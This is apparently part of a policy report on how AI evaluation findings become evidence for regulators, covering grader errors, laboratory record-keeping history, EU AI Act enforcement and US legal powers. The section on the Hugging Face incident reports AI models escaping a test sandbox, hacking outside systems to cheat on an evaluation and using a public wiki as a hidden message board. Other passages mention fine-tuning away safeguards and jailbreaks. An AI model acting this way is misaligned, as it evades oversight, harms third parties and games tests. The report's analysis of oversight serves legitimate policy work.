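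Graders also make mistakes, sometimes large ones. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each with a numerical answer that software could check. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but the specialists then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors in them. The team ran each agent only once on each version of the test and warns that another run could give a somewhat different score.

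In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six existing benchmarks. On three that draw on public sources, they examined 152 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol. They attributed 148 to defective questions, wrong reference answers or bad grading, and only 4 to the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for a correct formula because the model had written it in a different but equivalent form.

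On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, the same model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review. The review cut the set from 202 questions to 116, so the two scores do not cover the same questions. On this benchmark and the three public-source ones, the physicists looked only at questions the model had failed on every attempt, so they could find undeserved failures but not undeserved passes. An evaluator preparing evidence should check a random sample of both passes and failures.

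Regulators should worry about these errors because they made the models look weaker than they were. An official who cleared a model because of its low score would have been wrong through no fault of the developer.

Finally, the model may change after the test. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, although both versions went by the same name. Customers can change a model too. Also in 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues largely removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than $0.20. The same model can also perform differently from one provider to another, because some providers compress it to save money or configure it badly.

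A developer facing an order will often say that it has already replaced the version the evaluator tested. The evaluator can prepare by keeping a short set of tests to rerun quickly on the new version. The authority can also ask the developer what it changed and why the change would fix the problem.

Models may also behave differently during a test from how they behave in ordinary use.

### How chemical regulators made good records compulsory

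Fifty years ago, drug and pesticide regulators depended on safety studies that manufacturers commissioned, and mostly saw only the final reports. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), an Illinois company, did more than a third of US toxicology testing at its height.

In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), became suspicious of a rat study by Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT). Investigators then found that a faulty watering system had drenched the cages and killed animals in a room that staff called the Swamp. Technicians had marked some bodies "TBD", for "too badly decomposed" to examine. IBT had also replaced dead animals without recording it and made up results. Government audits rejected 618 of 867 IBT studies, and in 1983 a federal jury convicted three former IBT officials of fraud.

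The FDA proposed rules on Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) in 1976 and finalized them in 1978. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed in 1983. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted similar principles in 1981, and its members accept each other's safety data on that basis. GLP mainly governs who is responsible for a study, who checks it, and what the laboratory must keep, with few instructions about science.

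Each study has a single study director, a scientist with overall responsibility for running it, interpreting the data and writing the report. The director must make sure staff follow the protocol and must sign and date any change to it. If something looks wrong later, the regulator knows whom to question. AI evaluations often involve several teams and a shared code base, so a named director would be useful there too.

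The laboratory also needs a quality assurance unit whose members do not work on the studies they inspect. The unit keeps a list of all the laboratory's studies, which makes it harder for managers to hide an unwelcome one. It inspects each study in progress, reports problems to the director and management, and compares the final report with the raw data. The report must include a signed statement giving the dates of the unit's inspections. The FDA does not normally ask for the unit's internal criticisms, because staff might write less frankly if they expected the regulator to read them.

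A small AI evaluator could not afford a separate department, but it could ask a colleague from another project or pay another organisation to do the job. For the hypothetical trial, that person might watch a few sessions, check that the graders did not know who had access to the model, and trace all 20 successes back to the original records, which would take a few days in total.

When the study ends, the protocol, raw data, specimens and report go into an archive, with an index and one person in charge. For studies longer than four weeks, the laboratory must also keep a sample of each batch of the chemical. This is harder to do for AI, because an evaluator can archive its logs but rarely has a copy of the model, and the developer may withdraw that version within months. The developer would have to keep the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the settings it used to serve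 the model. The evaluator could record a digital fingerprint of the weights, so that everyone could later confirm that the stored model was the one tested.

Government inspectors visit laboratories and compare reports with the underlying records. If a laboratory refuses to let them in, the FDA will not consider its study in support of an application. It can also disqualify a laboratory for serious violations. Inspectors can check only some studies, and laboratories cannot be sure which ones they will pick.

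Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules make fraud harder, because more people have to take part and more records have to match, but they have not ended it. In March 1991 the EPA announced that it was investigating Craven Laboratories, a Texas company, over allegedly falsified pesticide data, and the owner later went to prison.

GLP also cannot ensure that a laboratory asks the right question. In 2009 John Peterson Myers, Frederick vom Saal and colleagues criticised regulators for relying on a few GLP studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, over a much larger number of academic studies that had found harm. They argued that the GLP studies used insensitive methods, including a strain of rat that hardly responds to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A imitates. Defenders of the GLP studies replied that these were larger and better documented, which could be true even if their methods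 were insensitive.

An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by keeping perfect records of a chemistry quiz when the authority needs to know whether a novice could do the work in a laboratory. The authority and independent subject experts should comment on the protocol before the test, which is the best time to catch this mistake. The developer should also have a chance to comment, because a developer that raised no objection at the start will find it harder to attack the method later.

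### Reporting standards for AI evaluations

AI evaluators have plenty of guidance, but most of it is voluntary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (August 2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. It recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of their public reports but share those details with an independent third party, such as an AI security institute, and include a statement from that party in the public report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from earlier that year with the checklist to find where developers could make their results easier to understand.

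NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026 that covers choosing a benchmark, running the test and analyzing the results. A companion NIST report on the statistics uses results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks to show how a better statistical model can give more precise estimates of uncertainty. This matters partly because a score on a fixed set of questions is not the same as the AI model's accuracy on all the similar questions the evaluator could have asked, which is what a legal decision will usually concern.

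The international network's guide, which followed in July 2026, leaves out human uplift studies, safeguard tests and the interpretation of results, and says that tests of AI agents need further guidance. Regulators need these parts most. An official could confirm that an evaluator followed every recommendation and still not know what the score implies about danger.

OpenAI suggests that the report state whether the test estimates a capability, compares models or tests safeguards. The evaluator should then describe the system, budget and methods, and how it looked for cheating, refusals and contaminated questions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes maximum transparency by default, so that other evaluators can judge the work and, where feasible, repeat it. UK AISI describes exceptions, including dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks.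 An authority would still need to see these, in confidence, since the developer will probably dispute them.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of whole companies. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. From the level, officials could see at once that an auditor with limited access had not ruled out deception, though they would still need the records behind the audit.

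An authority could give these standards more force, without writing a new one, by announcing that it will put little weight on a finding unless the evaluator has kept certain records and will open them to inspection. The FDA does much the same with laboratories. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI partly does this already by requiring model evaluations to show validity and reproducibility. The same conditions on records and inspection should apply to tests that developers submit as evidence of safety.

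### When US courts admit expert evidence

In a US federal court, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. The leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and unpublished reanalyses. The Supreme Court held that the judge must check whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and fits the facts of the case. Judges may consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has gone through peer review, its known error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely scientists accept it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to engineers and other technical experts.

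Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the main test. Since an amendment in December 2023, it has stated explicitly that the side calling the expert must show that all of the following are more likely than not:

- The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- The expert used reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

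The evaluator in the hypothetical case would probably get its basic result admitted. Randomised trials are a familiar method, and a dated protocol and a stated interval would address the questions about standards and error. A p-value of 0.07 would not necessarily keep the result out. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a case about what a drug company had to tell investors, the Supreme Court refused to treat statistical significance as a strict requirement and noted that courts often admit expert evidence on causation without it.

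The evaluator's conclusion that the model "gives dangerous help" is easier to challenge. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court let a trial judge exclude experts who had relied partly on studies of infant mice to explain an electrician's lung cancer, because the judge could find the gap between the data and the opinion too large. A developer would make the same argument about the gap between a harmless stand-in task and the real one. To answer it, the evaluator needs an expert who can explain, step by step, which skills the two tasks share.

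Agencies do not have to apply Rule 702 in their own proceedings, because the Federal Rules of Evidence govern courts. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency receive any oral or documentary evidence in a formal hearing, as long as it has a policy of excluding what is irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitious. Part of the reason agencies have more latitude is that judges screen experts to protect juries, who may not be able to tell good science from bad. Agency officials are supposed to be able to tell, so they can admit a weak study and give it little weight.

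In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), an expert at a disability benefits hearing had estimated how many jobs a claimant could do, partly from private surveys that the expert refused to hand over. The Supreme Court held that the refusal did not automatically make the testimony too weak to support the agency's decision, though in some cases it could damage an expert's credibility. This is limited reassurance for an AI evaluator, because a developer with billions of dollars at stake will fight harder over missing logs than a benefits claimant can. Some courts also expect agencies to respect the spirit of *Daubert*, as the federal appeals court in Chicago put it in *Niam v. Ashcroft* (2004).

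Some statutes require the authority to sue in an ordinary court to collect a fine, where Rule 702 applies in full. An evaluator rarely knows whether its finding will end up in court, so it should keep records that would satisfy a judge.

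## The European Union: from an alert to an order or a fine

Good records matter only if an authority has the power to act on them. The AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models on the EU market. The Commission enforces them through its AI Office.

The strictest rules apply to models with systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market in August 2025, the Commission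 must wait until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

A later amending law, the AI Omnibus, did not delay these powers. As the law firm Sorainen explains, it postponed certain rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI that produces non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material.

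A case against a developer can involve five steps:

| Step | Legal trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | A majority of the scientific panel |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to check compliance, or the panel needs it for its work | The Commission |
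| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is not enough to check compliance, or a systemic risk needs investigating | The AI Office, after consulting member states |
| Measures (Article 93) | Measures are "necessary and appropriate"; ordering mitigation also takes a serious concern arising from an evaluation | The Commission |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, including disobeying any of the Commission's demands | The Commission |

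Whoever decides on a step can choose not to take it. The Commission can also skip steps. For example, it can ask for information without an alert, or fine a developer for a breach without testing its model.

### The scientific panel and its alert

Article 68 provides for a panel of independent experts to support the AI Office. The European Commission lists 60 members, the maximum allowed, who serve renewable two-year terms. Most are academics, but some come from the evaluation field, including Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, and Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

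According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that the model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. An alert on the second ground can lead the Commission to put the model in that class, where the Article 55 duties apply, as Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. Every alert must give a contact point at the developer, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

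An alert requires only suspicion, but the voting threshold is high. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a majority of all the panel's members, 31 of the 60, must support an alert, so being absent has the same effect as voting no. The panel's rules of procedure may provide for silent approval, in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects in time. Using that procedure for alerts would make them easier to pass.

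Members can start preparing an alert at any time, but they depend on the Commission for much of the evidence. A request for a developer's internal documents must come from a rapporteur, the member in charge of the task, and at least 20 members must authorise it. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may read what the developer sends, so the other 57 members would have to vote without seeing it. The Commission also pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they are not paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative.

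Once it has a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use any of its powers or close the alert. It can ask for more information at any time before then, and the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives. If the Office refuses to get documents for the panel, it must give reasons. The regulation does not require reasons for closing an alert, even though that is the more serious decision.

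### Requests for information

Article 91 lets the European Commission demand the technical documents that the Act requires developers to keep, along with anything else it needs to check compliance. In its published answers on enforcement, the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

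The first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, each was titled "Simple request for information", and developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the Commission asked leading developers how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they deal with safety recommendations from outside. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

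The Commission's questions to developers about evaluators could be very useful to the evaluators. Suppose a developer answers that it gives evaluators generous access, but an evaluator's report lists three requests that the developer refused. The Commission could then investigate whether the answer was misleading, and it can fine a developer for a misleading answer even if the model is harmless.

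The word "simple" may matter too, because under EU competition law a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a "simple request" but not for ignoring it. To compel a reply, the Commission must follow up with a formal decision. Euractiv describes a similar process under the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a further request if the company does not reply and can fine it if it still does not respond.

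### Testing the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it has collected is not enough. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert. It must first consult the AI Board, a committee of member state representatives, but does not need the Board's consent. The Commission may appoint independent experts, including panel members, to carry out the evaluation.

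The details are in an implementing regulation that came into force on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It covers access to models, the selection of experts and the conduct of cases that may end in a fine. The European Commission must specify the technical means, components and conditions of access, so that a developer knows exactly what to provide. The law firm CMS says access under the draft could extend to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* notes that the draft also set criteria for the experts' independence.

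An appointment under Article 92 is the best position an outside evaluator can have in the EU system, because the developer risks a fine by refusing access and the finding goes directly to the authority that has to decide.

The Commission will probably need such help. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gave a similar figure for AI safety staff in June. A single large trial with human participants could occupy several of them for months. The AI Office has also appointed a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, to support its testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Abate is also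 on the scientific panel, which is allowed because the panel's rules require independence from AI developers but not from the AI Office. He could therefore help issue a qualified alert while also advising the office that receives it.

### Orders and fines

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a developer meet particular duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These requests are binding because Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply.

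The Commission can order mitigation only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The text sets no such condition for a withdrawal or recall, which need only meet the general requirement that measures be necessary and appropriate. But it would be strange if a recall needed less evidence than a mitigation such as an extra filter. A careful Commission would therefore evaluate the model before ordering a recall, because the developer would otherwise argue in court that the recall was disproportionate.

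Another gap is that the provision on ordering compliance leaves out Article 55. It covers only the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which are mainly about documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. If a developer has neglected its systemic-risk assessment, which is an Article 55 duty, the Commission has to use one of the other measures or a fine.

Before ordering anything, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The developer then avoids a formal finding against it, and the Commission gets an enforceable promise without having to prove a breach.

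A fine, unlike an order, always requires fault. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*, the developer must have acted "intentionally or negligently", and the maximum fine is 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access to a model, ignoring a request, disobeying a measure or breaking the Act's substantive rules. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its response. The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

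### How an evaluator without official status gets in

An evaluator can publish its report or email it to the AI Office, since the Commission can question a developer no matter what prompted the questions. But the AI Office has no duty to respond to an email. The formal routes offer a little more, and each suits a different kind of evaluator.

The scientific panel is the natural place to take evidence that a model is dangerous when its provider has not broken any rules. An evaluator can send its results to a panel member. If at least three members ask, the chair can have the panel's secretariat organise a hearing to gather evidence from outsiders. The Commission must publish the list of participants and the conclusions, so an evaluator with details of a working jailbreak would have to withhold some of those details.

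The other routes depend on an alleged violation. Anyone can use the public complaint tool, but it covers AI *systems* that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot that a company built on its own model. The tool is less suited to complaints about the underlying model. Complainants must identify themselves so that officials can assess their standing, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

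Companies that build products on someone else's model, called "downstream providers", can complain to the European Commission about the model. The Commission says they must explain why they qualify, give reasons for the complaint, and provide enough information for it to assess the alleged breach, preferably with documents attached. An evaluator that only tests a model is not a downstream provider. Its report could still be the main evidence in a downstream provider's complaint, and that provider, as a customer, may have more commercial influence over the developer than the evaluator does.

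The whistleblower tool is the only one of these channels that accepts anonymous reports. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, explains that it is open to people with a professional connection to a developer, including employees, contractors and shareholders. An evaluator working under contract inside a company would probably qualify, but one with an ordinary customer account probably would not.

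The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, and most of the relevant developers have signed it. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, unless a model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed or they have searched early and found nobody suitable. They also send the AI Office a report on each model, which must include any available reports from those evaluators. An adverse finding can therefore reach the regulator without the evaluator sending it, although confidentiality terms may limit what the developer passes on.

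The Code also asks signatories to give some outside evaluators free access after release and not to retaliate against those who test responsibly. Signatories should not normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. A developer that breaks these promises does not automatically break the Act, but will find it harder to rely on the Code as proof of compliance.

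### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, broke out of a test environment. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to take effect within days.

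Accounts differ on how the Commission learned of the hack. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from "a company blog post" (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both could be true if the notification came after the blog post, or if Benifei did not know about the notification. The notification's date matters because signatories of the Code promise a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it.

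The same question came up in September, when OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. A regulator that wants developers to report promptly should publish the dates on which it receives their reports, at least after an investigation is over.

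On 11 September Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. OpenAI had already handed over documents voluntarily, as had Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The requests, a milder step than those Regnier had described, came in October, nearly three months after the Hugging Face hack.

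The scientific panel held a special meeting on the incidents on 9 October and contributed questions to these requests. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel had real influence here without needing 31 votes. By early December the Commission had not announced any qualified alert, Article 92 evaluation or formal proceeding towards a fine. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, but an Article 92 evaluation is a separate legal step for the AI Office.

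The Act may not cover what happened. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether it applies to models that escape during testing. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the *New York Times* called this a murky area because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market.

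The Commission has decent answers. The exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so it would give OpenAI little help with any model already on sale in the EU at the time. Article 55 also requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Developers must notify the Commission while still developing a systemic-risk model, so the Act clearly covers some conduct before release. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, though OpenAI could reply that it never meant the test to leave the laboratory. The Commission's case looks fairly strong for a released model and much less certain for an unreleased one.

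The Commission also has political reasons for caution. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports that an open letter nevertheless urged the Commission to use its AI powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Four months in, the Commission has asked formal questions but hasn't yet shown how it will act on the answers.

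### The hypothetical case under the AI Act

Suppose the model in the hypothetical trial has systemic risk and is on sale in the EU, and the evaluator has no official status. Its finding could go through the following steps, and the process could stop at any of the first four without anyone having broken the law.

1. The panel. The evaluator sends its protocol, logs and report to a panel member. The gap of 20 percentage points between novices with and without the model is enough for suspicion, even with a p-value of 0.07 on Fisher's test. Members may still doubt that the risk is "concrete", because the novices worked on a harmless stand-in. If only 30 members vote in favour, there is no alert.
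2. The AI Office. If the alert passes, officials ask for the raw data and then have two weeks to decide. They could close the alert because the developer has since replaced the version that the evaluator tested.
3. The request for information. The developer sends in its own tests, along with evidence that its filters would have blocked most of the novices' questions. Officials may find this convincing and leave it there.
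4. The evaluation. If they are not convinced, the AI Office consults the Board, and the Commission appoints experts to repeat the trial with 73 novices in each group instead of 40. The experts may find a much smaller effect, or none.
5. The measure. If the experts confirm the result and show that the filters are weak, the Commission can order mitigation. The developer may instead offer to strengthen the filters and pay for regular retesting, and the Commission can make that offer binding. The case then ends in a binding measure, although nobody has proved a breach.
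6. The fine. The Commission would have to show fault. It could do so if the developer had never assessed this hazard, had hidden an unfavourable test or had later broken its commitment. A developer that assessed the hazard carefully and reached a different conclusion from the evaluator would be hard to fine, even if the evaluator turned out to be right.

These rules set a deadline only for the AI Office's decision on the alert. Recruiting and testing 146 novices would take months, and by then the developer might have released a newer model that the experts had not tested.

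## The United States: what existing federal and state law allows

In the United States, the evaluator from the hypothetical trial would have no equivalent of the EU's AI Office to write to. No federal statute authorizes an order against an AI model solely because the model is dangerous. A federal official who wants to act has to use a power that Congress created for another purpose, such as policing false advertising, or leave the matter to the states.

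### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main federal tester of frontier models. It is part of NIST, which writes standards and does not regulate companies. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with CAISI, then named the US AI Safety Institute, that gave it access to major new models before and after release. If a company stops cooperating, CAISI cannot fine it or block its model's release.

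The arrangement can work well when the developer wants to fix the problem. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day, which is less time than an order would have taken.

CAISI has less influence over a developer that has no agreement with it. In September 2025 it reported on publicly downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models tested. CAISI could only publish that result and pass it to other agencies.

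The June 2026 executive order on early access to models did not change this, because the scheme is voluntary. A president can tell federal agencies what to do, but usually needs a statute to give orders to a private company. The Supreme Court applied that limit in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. This requirement only gave the government information, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

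### Procurement, export controls and emergency powers

The government can act on a finding most easily as a customer. An agency can usually end a contract for its own convenience, without proving a breach, and it can require outside testing in the next one. To exclude a company from federal contracts generally, officials need a cause such as serious non-performance or a lack of business integrity. These powers affect only what the government buys. Officials can also use them in disputes unrelated to testing. In early 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and Anthropic sued.

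A false statement to a government customer is more serious. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. If a developer certified in a contract that it followed its safety framework, an audit showing otherwise could lead to such a case. A private person with inside knowledge can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. But the falsehood has to matter to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if officials know of a breach and keep paying, that is strong evidence that the breach did not matter. An agency that keeps paying after an adverse audit may therefore undermine the government's case.

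Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can, for reasons of national security or foreign policy, require a licence to export sensitive technology, even if the exporter has done nothing wrong. It can impose that requirement on a single company by letter. A finding that a model gives real help with weapons would be a good reason to control the export of its weights. In January 2025 Commerce issued a rule covering the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule.

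Under an export licence requirement, the developer could still sell the model to everyone in the United States. The Commerce Department has generally not treated remote use of software as an export, so foreign customers might still be able to use the model through the developer's servers. The controls also mostly exclude published software, so they are a poor remedy for a dangerous model whose weights are already on the internet.

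The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat". The threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad, and the transactions must involve a foreign interest. A finding about an American model sold to American customers hardly ever meets these conditions.

A foreign model fits this Act better. In June 2024 Commerce used rules based on the Act to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, because of its exposure to the Russian government. CAISI's results on DeepSeek could support a similar case. DeepSeek's lawyers would point out that the Act exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. The lawyers could also cite the Supreme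 Court's February 2026 decision that the Act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that judges will not read it broadly.

### The deception route

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that the product is dangerous.

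Outside test results have already served as evidence in such a case and led to a binding order, though the product was minor. The company Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text. In 2025 Workado accepted an FTC order that forbids accuracy claims without good evidence.

With a frontier developer, the published safety framework can play the part of the advertisement. If an auditor discovers that a developer skipped a safeguard test its framework had promised, the case would run roughly like this:

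1. The promise. FTC lawyers look for words that a reader would take as a commitment. "We will commission a test" is much better for them than "we aim to work with outside experts".
2. The conduct. The FTC demands the release records itself, so that the case does not depend on the auditor's copies.
3. The customers. The developer replies that nobody reads safety frameworks before opening a chatbot. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to buyers, but it would do well to find a bank or hospital that asked for the framework before signing a contract.
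4. The order. The FTC issues a complaint, and most companies settle. An order typically lasts 20 years and can require regular outside assessments.
5. The fine. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of the order.

Facebook went through all of these steps over its privacy promises. It accepted an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. AI changes a lot in seven years, so the order in the fourth step is the useful part of this process.

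An FTC deception claim needs a promise that the finding contradicts. Suppose a developer promised in its framework to add stronger filters to any model that doubles novices' success. The hypothetical trial, in which 35% of novices succeeded with the model and 15% without it, would then be evidence that the developer owed those filters. Even without such a promise, the FTC could call the release "unfair", but it would have to show that the release was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits did not outweigh.

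Developers can protect themselves by promising less. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much depends on a framework's wording. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that the model had reached the framework's "high" cybersecurity threshold and that OpenAI had released it without the required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". An auditor with internal records could have determined whether the safeguards existed, but could not have resolved the disagreement over whether the framework required them.

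The White House accord of September 2026 may become enforceable in the same indirect way. A signatory that misses the deadline for hiring an auditor has broken a voluntary pledge, but if it tells customers it has hired one when it has not, it has made an ordinary false claim.

The FTC must also be willing to bring a case. In December 2025 it set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing service, as part of the administration's effort to remove burdens on AI. State attorneys general have their own consumer laws and are currently more willing than the FTC to bring cases.

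### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws specifically on frontier developers, and a bill in Congress could override those laws. The main duties in all three apply to "large" developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
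| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who must have an audit | Nobody | Nobody | Large developers, every year |
| Who receives the audit report | No report required | No report required | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| Main violations | Missing documents or incident reports, misleading statements, breaking one's own framework | Much the same as California | The same, plus having no audit |
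| Who sues | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, and warns that few firms will have both the auditing experience and the AI safety knowledge to do them. Latham & Watkins dates the signing to 7 July, but Dougherty (2026), who photographed the ceremony for Capitol News Illinois, dates it to 6 July.

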